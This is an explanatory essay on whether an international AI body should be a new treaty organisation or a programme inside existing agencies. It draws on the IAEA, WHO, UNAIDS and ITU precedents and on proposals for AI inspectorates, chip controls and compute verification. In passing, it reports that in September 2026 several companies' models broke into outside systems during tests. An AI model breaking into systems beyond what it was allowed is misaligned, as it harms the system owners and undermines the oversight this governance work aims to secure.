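# New organisation or joint programme: how to set up an international AI body, and what the IAEA and WHO precedents show

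## What separates a programme from an organisation

An international body for artificial intelligence (AI) is an institution through which several governments work together on AI, for example by assessing the science, setting standards, training officials or checking that developers keep to agreed limits. Governments can create such a body in two main ways. They can found a new organisation by treaty, with its own member states, governing organ, secretariat and budget. Or they can run a programme, which has no founding treaty of its own and consists of defined joint work carried out by one or more existing agencies. An intermediate option is a staged design, in which a programme starts inside an existing agency, the host, and may later become an organisation.

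Calls for a global AI body multiplied in 2023, but the people making them had different models in mind. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, wanted something like CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, as Nabil recounts in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, favoured a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Another common comparison is the World Health Organization (WHO), which coordinates international health work. All three are treaty organisations, but WHO also hosts several bodies that are not, so its rules help show how a treaty organisation differs from a hosted body.

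### Legal personality

A treaty organisation can sign contracts, hold property and make agreements in its own name. Lawyers call this capacity legal personality. A programme has none of its own, so it has to rely on its host's.

The International Law Commission, the UN's body of jurists for developing and codifying international law, defines an international organisation in its *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (2011) as one that is founded by a treaty or another instrument under international law and has its own international legal personality. In 2023 the Commission's drafting committee added that the body must have an organ "capable of expressing a will distinct from that of its members". The wording was a compromise. According to Paparinskis (2023), in *Settlement of international disputes to which international organizations are parties*, some members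 thought personality was enough and found the word "will" unclear, while others held that personality follows from having a distinct will.

In practice, a distinct will means that an organisation's board can decide by majority vote, and the decision counts as the organisation's own even if some members opposed it. A club of governments can issue only what every member is willing to endorse.

Many organisations also have immunity from national courts. Fife (2026), in *Settlement of disputes to which international organizations are parties*, says this immunity is meant to protect their independent and effective functioning. It might matter a good deal to an AI body that held companies' confidential test results, since a court in one member state could otherwise try to order their release. A programme can have this immunity only through its host.

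### From network to treaty organisation

Four questions distinguish the forms of international body better than their names do: who decides, who employs the staff, where the money comes from, and how the body can close. In its staff manual, WHO lists "alliance", "network", "programme" and "task force" among the words used in the titles of partnerships, but says the list is not a typology.

An informal network is the loosest form. One example is the UN's Inter-Agency Working Group on Artificial Intelligence, which brings together more than 40 UN entities under the joint lead of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency. The group wrote the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024). A network's members decide together, usually by consensus. Each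 pays its own staff, and there may be no common budget. The network ends when its members stop meeting. Governments also form networks, and the G7 and G20 are the best-known examples.

A hosted programme has a board and a secretariat, while the host supplies legal cover, staff contracts and accounts. WHO's *Report on hosted partnerships* (2024) lists four, including Unitaid, which began as a facility for buying medicines, and the Partnership for Maternal, Newborn and Child Health. Under WHO's rules, each partnership's board decides on direction, work plans and budgets, but WHO normally has a seat on the board and may refuse to carry out a decision that conflicts with its own rules. The secretariat's staff are WHO staff. Donors' money goes into a dedicated account outside WHO's programme budget, and WHO need not carry out any part of the work until it has the funds or written commitments for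 them. The board or WHO can end the arrangement on six months' written notice. The partnership must keep a reserve for long-term staff liabilities, because WHO does not take these on.

Several agencies own a joint programme together, though one of them still administers it. UNAIDS, the UN's programme on HIV/AIDS, describes itself as the only cosponsored joint programme in the UN system (*PCB-57, Dec 2025, registration*, 2025). Six agencies founded it and five more had joined by 2012. Its founding texts, reprinted in the UNAIDS governance handbook (2020), give policy and budget decisions to a board with 22 elected states. Five non-governmental organisations also attend, without a vote. The UN Secretary-General appoints the executive director on the agencies' consensus recommendation. WHO issues the staff contracts under its own staff rules and holds the trust fund, which takes voluntary contributions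 from governments, agencies, companies and individuals.

The agencies' founding memorandum has no clause on closing UNAIDS. This gap mattered when the Secretary-General proposed closing the programme by the end of 2026, as Cullinan (2026) reports in *UNAIDS Board Rejects ‘Sunsetting’, Opting Instead For Transformation*. On 26 October 2026 the board voted unanimously to keep UNAIDS and restructure it, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). So the lack of a treaty does not by itself make a body easy to close. A board with its own constituency can resist closure, at least for a time, even when the head of the wider system wants it.

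In a treaty organisation, the member states make the decisions, typically through an assembly of all members and a smaller board that meets more often. The organisation employs its own staff. Only the member states can close it, either under the treaty's procedure or by a new agreement. A single government can usually withdraw, but the organisation continues without it.

Organisations and programmes are also funded differently. Members of a treaty organisation normally owe assessed contributions, which are compulsory dues set by an agreed scale. If the scale puts a state's share at 5 per cent and the members adopt a budget of $200 million, the state owes $10 million, even if it dislikes that year's work plan. Voluntary contributions are money that donors choose to give, often for a named purpose, and can stop giving. Treaty organisations take voluntary money as well, sometimes a great deal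 of it, but unlike UNAIDS, they can also require their members to pay.

Some bodies do not fit this pattern. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, is a foundation under Swiss law, so it has legal personality without a treaty. Conversely, states can conclude a treaty and give it only a small secretariat or support unit, as they did for the convention banning biological weapons.

### How each form comes into being

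A treaty organisation begins with a proposal, usually from one government or a small group. Delegations then negotiate the text, which has to settle the body's functions, voting rules, organs and funding. Once they have adopted it, governments sign. Signing signals an intention to join and obliges a state not to undermine the treaty in the meantime, but it does not normally bind the state to the treaty's terms. A state consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty. Many constitutions require a vote in parliament first, and the United States Constitution requires the approval of two-thirds of the senators present.

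A treaty enters into force when it becomes binding on the states that have ratified it. Its text sets the condition, usually a certain number of ratifications and sometimes ratification by particular states. Until then the organisation does not legally exist, although a preparatory commission can do some of its work. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force, but the preparatory commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization has run a monitoring system for decades. After entry into force the members hold their first assembly, elect a board, appoint a head, and adopt a scale of dues and a first budget. An agreement with the host country covers premises and immunities. Regular hiring begins only after these steps.

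A programme doesn't need national ratifications, but it has its own steps. For a hosted partnership, WHO's Executive Board must approve the proposal, the two sides must agree on hosting terms, and donors must commit money. A joint programme needs the consent of several agencies at once. Before UNAIDS was set up, a working group of the six founding agencies met for over a year and drew up three options, according to a United Nations (1995) meeting record. WHO's Executive Board chose the joint programme, and the boards of four other agencies endorsed it, with the World Bank's support. The UN's Economic and Social Council approved it in July 1994. The memorandum then took effect once the six agency heads had signed it, and UNAIDS formally opened on 1 January 1996.

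Getting from the Council's resolution to the launch took about seventeen months, on top of the working group's year. A joint programme saves time because of who has to agree to it. Six officials signed for UNAIDS, each answerable to a board that had already met and could meet again soon, whereas a treaty needs the approval of dozens of parliaments, each with its own schedule.

### Function and form

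Much of the argument over an "IAEA for AI" or a "CERN for AI" runs together what a body does and how states constitute it. Maas and Villalobos, in *International AI Institutions* (2023), sort the proposals by function alone. They find seven models:

- building scientific consensus;
- building political consensus and setting norms;
- coordinating policy and regulation;
- enforcing standards or restrictions;
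- stabilising crises and responding to emergencies;
- joint research;
- distributing benefits or access.

They count 49 proposals for new AI institutions across the seven, and they judge most of the proposals vague about the attributes the institution would need.

Bodies with the same function can take different legal forms. Maas and Villalobos place both the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) under the scientific assessment model. The WMO is a treaty organisation with its own members and dues. The IPCC has no founding treaty. The WMO and the UN Environment Programme set it up in 1988, and its secretariat sits in the WMO's headquarters. Governments therefore got an authoritative account of climate science from a body housed within another organisation. Joint research bodies differ in the same way. CERN was founded by treaty, while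 the Human Genome Project, a publicly funded effort across several countries, had none. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) also separate function from form, describing four possible AI institutions as roles that either existing or new bodies could fill.

The separation reaches its limit in enforcement. The enforcement model includes both the IAEA and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, an informal arrangement among exporting states. Both work against the spread of nuclear weapons, but the suppliers coordinate export licences that each government issues at home, while IAEA inspectors enter facilities under binding agreements with the states concerned. An informal body can take on part of an enforcement function, but it cannot give itself the right to enter facilities.

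Training specialists, one of the more modest things an AI body could do, is not among the seven. Maas and Villalobos left out capacity-building organisations because AI proposals rarely took that form, but the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination counts capacity-building among the functions that AI governance needs. A workforce hub, meaning a centre or network under an existing agency that trains, connects or deploys specialists from many countries, would count as capacity-building.

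### Where the AI bodies stand

Most of the AI bodies that governments and agencies launched or proposed between 2020 and 2026 sit towards the looser end of the range.

| Body | Form | Legal cover |
|---|---|---|
| UN Inter-Agency Working Group on AI | Network of agencies | None of its own |
| G7 Hiroshima Process (2023) | Informal process among governments | None of its own |
| AI summits (from 2023) | Conference series with changing hosts | None of its own |
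| International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) | Network of government institutes | None of its own |
| High-level Advisory Body on AI (2023) | Temporary expert panel | United Nations |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue (2025) | Standing bodies under a General Assembly resolution | United Nations |
| Global Partnership on AI (2020) | Hosted programme | Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development |
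| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | Treaty without an organisation of its own | Council of Europe |
| World AI Cooperation Organization (proposed 2025) | Separate organisation, by design | Its own, by design |

None of them is a joint programme like UNAIDS, so anyone who recommends that form for AI is relying on a single precedent, from public health.

### Four tests

A government in a hurry will first ask how long a new body takes to start. The useful measure is the time from the public proposal to the day when staff are at work with money to spend. A signing ceremony in between proves little. Bodies also differ in their powers, since some may only advise while others may bind their members and send inspectors. A fast start is worth less if the task needs authority that the body lacks.

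Money and membership are linked because the states that join an organisation also owe its dues. For an AI body, it also matters which states join, since it can have a hundred members and still lack the few countries whose companies build the most advanced systems. Survival means continuing to do the job. Legal existence is a weak measure of survival, because an organisation can keep its treaty and headquarters for years after its members have lost interest.

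A form that does well on one test may do badly on another, sometimes for the same reason. For example, the parliamentary vote on a treaty organisation delays it by years but also turns a government's promise to pay into a legal debt.

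## The case for a new organisation

Supporters of a treaty organisation for AI usually base their case on the tasks it would have to perform. A programme inside an existing agency can publish reports, train officials and convene meetings. It is harder to see how it could inspect a data centre that a government would rather keep closed, write rules that bind states, or hold test results that rival companies and armies regard as secret. Supporters argue that these tasks require staff who answer only to the organisation, a legal mandate that states have accepted in advance, and dues that members owe even if they dislike its findings.

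Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2020), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, explain why states sometimes accept such a body. Following the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, they judge how "hard" an arrangement is by how precise its rules are, how strongly they bind states, and how much interpretation and enforcement is left to a third party. Hard arrangements make promises more credible, because breaking them has worse consequences, and they spare members from renegotiating whenever one of them is unhappy. States tend to accept the loss of autonomy when violations are likely and hard to detect. Erdélyi and Goldsmith think this is true of AI, because a state that cheats could gain a good deal of power and weaker states lack the technical skill to spot violations.

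The need to protect secrets also favours a new organisation. Ho and colleagues expect some states to resist inspections for fear of exposing secrets to their adversaries. An organisation with its own staff rules can discipline an inspector who leaks, whereas a hosted secretariat depends on its host for both staff discipline and immunity from national courts.

A similar argument applies to funding. A government whose companies fail an inspection can retaliate by cutting a voluntary contribution, but it cannot withhold assessed dues without openly breaching its obligations.

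One objection to a new organisation is that existing treaty organisations, such as the ITU, already have their own staff, dues and immunities. But they lack the power to inspect AI developers. To grant it, their members would have to amend the founding treaty or conclude a new one, and parliaments would have to ratify the result. Supporters of a new organisation can therefore fairly say that, for inspection and binding rules, using an existing agency saves less time than it seems to. However, the need for a new treaty does not show that a new organisation is needed too.

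### From discussion forum to inspectorate

Proposals for an international AI organisation came before the chatbots that made the idea popular. *Towards an unanimous international regulatory body for responsible use of Artificial Intelligence* (Chidambaram, 2017) argued for one international regulator covering every application of AI. Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2018) proposed a milder International Artificial Intelligence Organisation, which would bring governments, companies and academics together to discuss policy and set standards but would have no inspectors.

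In their 2020 version, Erdélyi and Goldsmith conceded that a new body was "not necessarily the best" way to reach those goals, because the OECD, UNESCO and the Global Partnership on AI had started work that might serve. Their proposal, one of the earliest for a new AI organisation, was in effect a staged one. Any new body would begin informally, sit in a neutral country and issue non-binding recommendations, guidelines and standards. They thought strong oversight and enforcement would probably become indispensable in the long run, because governments would be tempted to cheat. For the time being, they saw too little agreement on what to regulate, and they expected governments to guard their authority over national security and their information about the technology.

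By 2023 some of the proposals had become much more demanding. In the post *Governance of superintelligence*, Sam Altman and two OpenAI colleagues called for an international authority over all projects above some threshold of capability or computing power. It would inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how developers deploy and secure their models.

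### The Advanced AI Governance Agency

Ho and colleagues describe such a body in more detail and call it an Advanced AI Governance Organization or Agency. It would write the safety standards itself. Its members could be governments alone, or governments together with companies and civil society. Because international standard-setting is slow, Ho and colleagues suggest that the agency work with faster expert bodies, and that a smaller group of states deal with urgent risks first. National regulators would then put the standards into domestic law, with technical and perhaps financial help from the agency.

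Monitoring is optional in this design, and the agency might do it alone or with industry groups. Ho and colleagues rank the options by how intrusive they are. In the least intrusive, states report on their own compliance, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. A stricter agency would check whether each country had adopted the right regulations, and sometimes whether it enforced them. The Financial Action Task Force, which works against money laundering, and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) both do this. In the most intrusive, inspectors would find and visit large data centres, somewhat as IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues warn that more intrusive monitoring may make agreement harder to reach.

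Certification belongs to the monitoring function, and the most important certificate would apply to a country. The agency could not itself impose penalties for a breach, but other states could refuse to import AI from a country without a certificate, much as, according to Ho and colleagues, states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification. They could also make access to advanced AI or computing resources conditional on participation.

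Suppose a government lets its developers release models without the tests that the standard requires. The agency's reviewers find the gap and refuse a certificate. Developers in that country lose customers in every state that applies the import ban, and they press their own government to fix the law. This would work well against a small exporter, but it might not work at all against the United States, because the importing states would cut themselves off from some of the best systems available.

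Much of this design could also work without a treaty. The Financial Action Task Force has no founding treaty, and its secretariat sits inside the OECD. Ho and colleagues note that many states outside its full membership still adopt its standards because they think it is in their interest. Of the agency's possible functions, only inspecting data centres clearly needs the kind of legal mandate on which the case for a new organisation rests.

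### An agency with chip controls behind it

Belfield's "four institutions" paper, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), mainly adds a stronger penalty. It proposes an International AI Agency that would develop safeguard standards for the most advanced models, carry out monitoring and inspections, and promote research and access to the technology. Belfield contrasts this with a plan by Robert Trager and colleagues for an organisation, modelled on ICAO, that would certify whole jurisdictions. His agency would look at particular companies and computing facilities, although he treats the difference as one of degree.

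A second agreement would enforce the safeguards. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), parties may not export nuclear material to states that fall short of IAEA safeguards. Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would likewise stop its members from exporting large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant. He expects the threat to be effective because chips become outdated within a few years, so a state could not rely on a stockpile. The supply chain is also narrow, with only one to three companies involved in many of its steps, whereas each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. He estimates that the controlled chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so the controls would not affect ordinary computing.

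He would build the agency up in phases:

1. National AI safety institutes test new frontier models.
2. The institutes share data and methods through their international network.
3. Governments agree common safeguards at the AI summits.
4. Monitoring begins, at first by comparing what companies publish with what they promised, and later by remote cryptographic checks.
5. Inspectors try out visits to the largest data centres, perhaps examining only randomly chosen chips.

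The caution about visits has a precedent in the 1990s, when, as Belfield recalls, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared exposing its trade secrets.

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" have said that states do not agree on the danger, and that software is too intangible to inspect. Belfield replies that the key governments already agree that frontier AI could threaten national security. He grants that scientists have not reached a consensus, and he expects testing to supply the evidence. He also argues that training is tangible, even if the trained model may not be. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations used to measure the size of a training run. A run 10,000 times larger, which he thinks possible by 2030, would need tens of millions of high-end chips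 and five gigawatts of power, which would be hard to hide from inspectors.

Belfield thinks China would probably stay outside the agency, because China objects to American chip controls and Western countries worry about espionage. An agency of American allies could hold its members to common standards and put pressure on chip importers, but it could not inspect China, the main competitor whose progress its members fear.

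He also reports that France's National AI Commission called for a World AI Organization to set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them. This proposal is separate from the World AI Cooperation Organization proposed in 2025.

### The demands of 2025 and 2026

The widest powers appear in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that believes superintelligent AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The ceiling is low, since DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone could download in 2025, took roughly four times as much computation. Anyone with more computing power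 than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility, where inspectors would have continuing physical access to the chips. The treaty would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer, and authorities would use interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance.

An executive council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification. States that broke the rules or stayed outside could face sanctions, visa bans and chip export controls, and the coalition would disrupt dangerous projects if it had to. The paper acknowledges that the political will for this does not yet exist.

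Their draft complicates the argument for independent staff because it gives special weight to verification that the United States and China carry out themselves, partly through their intelligence agencies, as neither trusts the other. In the most ambitious of these proposals, international inspectors therefore supplement national ones. A treaty must still grant inspectors access, but the two powers would not rely on an international secretariat to tell them whether the other was cheating.

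Public calls multiplied in September 2026, after several companies' models broke into outside systems during tests. On 16 September the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, warned that isolated, unverifiable voluntary pauses would not solve the problem (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). In November he asked for a framework with "credible and independent oversight" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026).

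One of the candidates to succeed him used stronger language. Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian-Lebanese diplomat nominated by Tonga, told the news agency AFP that governments should regulate AI as they regulate nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). In the Lithuanian version of the story, Lrytas' *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she also says that the United States and China must reach an understanding on the technology, but does not propose an agency or list any powers. A day later, in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the chemical weapons inspectorate, pointed to nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as risks that the world had already learned to govern.

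Stan Karanasios, an information systems professor at the University of Queensland, wants an international body modelled on ICAO and the IAEA, with mandatory third-party audits of AI models (Human Resources Director, *Global AI governance body needed to address growing risks, expert says*, 2026). He argued that "an imperfect instrument" is better than trusting AI companies.

The same article describes another route to independent scrutiny. More than 100 experts, including Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed a letter asking frontier companies to embed outside evaluators. The evaluators would have the same access as senior employees and full editorial control, and would accept no payment that depended on their findings. A company could grant all of this by contract without waiting for a government, but it could also let the contract lapse. The signatories say that embedded evaluation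 should complement wider oversight.

### Would one central body work better?

Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, drew six considerations from the history of trade, climate and other regimes. Whether to centralise is a slightly different question from whether to choose an organisation or a programme, because governments could centralise AI work in an existing agency, and a new organisation that nobody deferred to would only add one more body to the field. Still, most of their points about a central body apply to the proposals above.

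One argument for centralisation is that a single authority can have the political power to influence both states and other institutions. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is so strong that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Environmental governance has suffered from having no such central authority. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged the use of hydrofluorocarbons even though they are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took nearly three decades to agree on a correction. However, the WTO had American support, and Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that such institutions may simply reflect the power of the states that back them. The WTO is therefore weak evidence that an AI organisation would be powerful if the United States opposed it.

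When many bodies work on one subject, each needs a secretariat and has to compete for scarce machine-learning specialists. Poorer states and civil society groups also cannot afford to attend every meeting. A central body reduces these problems, provided that it replaces some of the existing forums.

A central institution, however, risks being slow to create and brittle afterwards. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and eight more to enter into force. In 1947, 19 countries agreed a 26 per cent cut in tariffs in eight months, whereas the trade round that began in 1986, with 125 parties, took 91 months to agree a 38 per cent cut. Cihon and colleagues expect AI talks to be especially slow, because a few states have far more at stake than the rest and expertise is so uneven. A central organisation would give lobbyists a single target, although powerful interests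 can also influence a scattered system by sending people to every forum. A flagship body that failed in public could discredit later attempts, and one that survived without achieving much might block something better.

The paper's reply is that brittleness depends on how the treaty is designed. A treaty can provide for periodic renegotiation, let members add modules, state principles instead of detailed rules, or expire on a set date. Belfield's phases serve a similar purpose, since governments would learn from lighter monitoring before they accepted inspections. These devices help an organisation adapt but do little to speed up ratification.

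Another argument against a central body is that the stricter its rules, the fewer states will join. Negotiators of the Paris Agreement kept its legal obligations light so that an American president could join without Senate approval, which left every other party with the same light obligations. Separate agreements on narrower subjects might let a major power accept some rules while refusing others. Cihon and colleagues doubt that a central AI body could have both strength and universal membership, especially as the leading AI states may be the most averse to regulation.

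Belfield proposes putting countries that stay out at a disadvantage. A country that needs imported chips might accept strict safeguards in order to get them, even if it would otherwise have stayed out. This incentive is much weaker for the United States, which helps control the chip supply, and for China, if it stays out and makes its own chips. Scher and colleagues would instead make those two states the founders, expecting nearly every other country to follow. Both proposals depend on US support, and the second also depends on China's.

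Forum shopping, which means moving an issue to whichever institution seems likely to give the result one wants, can help powerful states escape inconvenient rules, but it can also help everyone else get round a deadlock. Rich countries resisted efforts to deal with intellectual property at the UN's trade and development conference and eventually took the subject to the WTO, over the protests of developing states. Campaigners for a ban on landmines also changed forum, and they got a treaty. A single AI authority would make both uses of forum shopping harder.

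The benefit to policy coordination is similarly uncertain. A single body can prevent conflicting mandates, but separate institutions can also adjust to each other without a central authority, as several have done in cutting greenhouse gas emissions. Sometimes they merge, as a patchwork of trade agreements did in the WTO, though that took decades.

Cihon and colleagues concluded that a well-designed central body could be worth having, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than fragmentation. They did not weight their considerations by task, though the right weights depend on it. For a body that trains officials, being easy to join matters a great deal and legal power hardly matters. An inspection body with no right of entry would be useless however many countries joined, so supporters can reasonably put legal powers ahead of wide membership.

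### What would weaken the case

Cihon and colleagues suggest monitoring whether existing AI bodies contradict one another, whether they coordinate, and whether they fill gaps on their own. Surveys of practitioners and systematic comparison of the bodies' documents could provide the evidence. If the existing bodies did well on these measures, and especially if they began to cover the most dangerous systems, a new organisation would have less to add.

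The inspection argument also rests on Belfield's stated assumption that frontier AI will keep needing enormous concentrations of chips. If better algorithms let developers build dangerous systems with modest hardware, or if they could spread training across many small sites, inspectors would have no obvious sites to inspect and chip controls would become ineffective.

Better remote verification would also weaken the case for a new organisation. If chips had reliable built-in checks, rival governments might verify an agreement directly, with only a small international staff. For now, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible but that physical inspection can often take their place, which supports having an inspectorate.

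The strongest evidence against the case for a new organisation would be a programme under an existing agency that obtained confidential access to frontier models in several rival countries, kept the results secret, and kept working after embarrassing one of its main donors. Supporters of a new organisation say a hosted programme cannot do these things, and their claim that the work needs its own organisation would then be hard to sustain.

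## The case for a programme among existing agencies

Most of the work governments have agreed to do together on AI consists of shared scientific assessments, technical standards, training for officials and advice on regulation, none of which requires a right to enter sites. Before a new organisation could do this work, it would have to acquire member states, legal immunities, a payroll and people who know the subject, all of which existing agencies already have. Supporters of a programme add that AI cuts across fields that different agencies already cover, and that governments can easily correct or close a programme if they have misjudged the problem.

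### What the agencies already have

The white paper by the UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination draws on a survey of 45 UN entities and interviews with ten of them. The respondents named more than 50 laws and other instruments that apply to AI or related subjects, from human rights treaties and labour standards to technical specifications. Only some deal with AI directly. The broadest is UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which 193 states adopted in November 2021, a year before the release of ChatGPT. Reports using UNESCO's method for assessing a country's readiness for AI have since covered more than 50 countries. The report on Chile recommended updating the country's data protection and cybersecurity laws.

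The agencies also have members and procedures in place. ITU's members include more than 1,000 companies, universities and other bodies, and its fast-track process can approve a technical standard in as little as five weeks. However, the white paper also says that some international standards take several years to introduce, test and adopt.

The white paper concludes that several entities should share the work of governing AI. A system that reads X-rays, one that helps to fly an aircraft and one that sorts job applications may run on the same underlying model, but they can fail in different ways. WHO, ICAO and the International Labour Organization already know the hospitals, airlines and employers concerned. A central AI agency would have to hire people with the same knowledge or keep asking these agencies for advice.

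This is strong evidence that the agencies cover the field on paper, but weaker evidence that they cover it well, because the agencies described themselves and the white paper expressly avoids judging the quality of the instruments. The white paper also recommends that the UN system develop more of its own AI expertise, and it finds no internationally coordinated way for people harmed by AI to seek redress.

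Nabil, of the National Taxpayers Union Foundation, a Washington think tank, reached a similar conclusion in a 2023 submission to the UN's technology envoy. He pointed out that autonomous weapons, facial recognition and poor countries' access to AI belong to arms control, human rights and development, which have separate institutions and politics. UN talks had struggled to reach agreement even on autonomous weapons, a single well-defined subject. He feared that an agency responsible for everything would take on every such dispute. He wanted working groups to identify the fields where AI causes a problem, set an objective for each, and check whether a UN body was well placed to pursue it. That body would start an AI initiative only after these steps.

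Nabil argues against a global agency "without a specific mandate", so his argument does little to weaken the case for a narrow inspectorate such as Belfield's, which would deal only with the most advanced models. He also accepts that some future safety risks might require a new institution.

The most developed version of the argument is Klein and Patrick's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank. Klein and Patrick expect AI governance to take the form of a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping institutions with none above the others. Climate policy already works this way, through a UN convention, a scientific panel, dedicated funds, development banks, the G20 and a coalition of cities, among others.

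Klein and Patrick give three reasons why this approach suits AI. Governments need progress on several problems at once, so it makes sense to divide the work. They can also vary the membership, using universal bodies for some subjects and small coalitions for others. And they can start with non-binding agreements while treaties remain out of reach. Klein and Patrick would mostly extend the mandates of existing institutions and make them "as AI literate as possible, as soon as possible".

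However, a regime complex can include new organisations, and they think some functions may need one. In 2024 they found no existing international body that governments could adapt to assess the science of AI. Their paper is a good argument against a single authority, but it supports programmes only for functions an existing agency can already perform.

### Why states try existing bodies first

Political scientists have a theory of why governments so often turn to the bodies they have. Jupille, Mattli and Snidal (2013), in *Institutional Choice and Global Commerce*, describe four strategies for dealing with a new problem, which governments consider in order:

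1. Use the body that normally handles such problems. A new virus, for example, goes to WHO.
2. Select one of several bodies that could take the problem. Canada, Mexico and the United States could take a trade dispute to their regional agreement or to the WTO.
3. Change an existing body's basic rules, for instance by revising its treaty.
4. Create a new body.

Jupille and colleagues assume that governments have limited knowledge and foresight, start from what already exists, and stop at the first option that is good enough. In the standard model of rational choice, decision-makers instead compare the final results of every option and pick the best.

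Suppose, for example, that governments would accept any arrangement worth at least 50 points. An existing agency would give them 55, while a new organisation would give them 80, minus 15 for the effort of founding it. Governments that compared every option would found the new organisation, for a net 65. Governments that followed the four steps would stop at the agency and never work out what a new organisation was worth. If an accident then showed that the agency was worth only 30, they would start looking again, first at other agencies, then at amending a mandate, and last at a new treaty.

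Governments are more likely to turn to existing bodies when risk and uncertainty are high, as they are with AI. They do not know which dangers will prove serious, what a new organisation would cost them, or whose companies its rules would favour. Uncertainty can occasionally make it easier to found something new, though. In the book's *Conclusion*, Jupille and colleagues report that states reached some trade agreements quickly because they could not foresee how much the new rules would affect who gained, and that they then fought over changing those rules.

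The theory also predicts when states will create a new body. The chapter *International institutional choice* (2013) argues that the worse existing bodies fit the problem, the more willing states become to accept the cost and risk of creating one. They are most likely to do so after a general breakdown or in a major crisis. The Second World War, for example, led to the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and NATO. Without such a shock, creating a new body can take a long time. Merchants were calling for an international court to settle trade disputes in Egypt by about 1850, but the Mixed Courts did not open until 1876.

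On this account, public alarm over the AI break-ins of 2026 would lead to a new organisation only if governments also decided that the existing forums clearly could not cope.

The theory describes what governments do, which is not necessarily to choose well. An arrangement that is good enough for the governments negotiating it may be far from the best available, and when the technology is changing fast, they may find out late that it was not even good enough.

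### Cheap to start, change and leave

Informal organisations, networks of officials and public-private partnerships cost substantially less on average than treaty bodies to create, run, change and leave, and they take less authority away from states (Abbott and Faude, 2020, *Choosing low-cost institutions in global governance*). Abbott and Faude therefore expect governments to create new bodies more readily than they would under the theory that new bodies are a last resort. A hosted programme fits both accounts, because it is a new body that uses existing ones.

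Being able to change course easily is valuable when nobody is sure what the task will be in five years. ITU and WHO ran a focus group on AI for health from 2018, and in 2023 they replaced it with a larger initiative without asking any parliament to vote. Britain gave the International AI Safety Report, a review of the science on risks from advanced AI, an initial mandate of one year. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) treats the short mandate as an implicit admission that later editions might have to look different. Closing a large programme with its own constituency is harder, as the attempt to end UNAIDS showed.

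The popularity of informal bodies does not prove that they work better than treaties. Abbott and Faude note that such bodies give more power to executives, officials and private groups, who then have their own reasons to prefer them.

### Three agencies and one initiative

The Global Initiative on AI for Health is the clearest example of an AI programme that several agencies run together. ITU, WHO and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) launched it in July 2023. WIPO says that ITU works on technical standards, WHO on safe and ethical use in health systems, and WIPO on intellectual property. According to ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health*, a steering committee with three members from each agency makes the final decisions, and staff from all three form the secretariat.

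The initiative had a name, hosts and a first meeting within four months. ITU counted nearly 400 participants from 42 countries at that meeting in Riyadh, many of them online. They decided to revive some of the focus group's working groups, but the steering committee had to confirm the decision. The committee is supposed to meet at least twice a year, but according to a later ITU concept note, it first met in September 2024, fourteen months after the launch.

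Detailed work plans came later still, in March 2025, at a second meeting held in Singapore. Of the 151 people who attended, 40 were there in person. Four working groups on data, evaluation, intellectual property and regulation settled their tasks at the meeting (ITU, 2025). The regulatory group planned a template law that countries could adapt, based on an analysis of more than 60 jurisdictions. The evaluation group chose to write toolkits for governments and leave product certification to others.

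The three agencies supply the secretariat, but no government owes the initiative dues. The data group reported that resource commitments were unclear, and it relied on volunteers and contributions in kind. WHO was looking for money so that participation would not be limited to experts who could pay their own way. The initiative also invites outside organisations to join as donors or partners.

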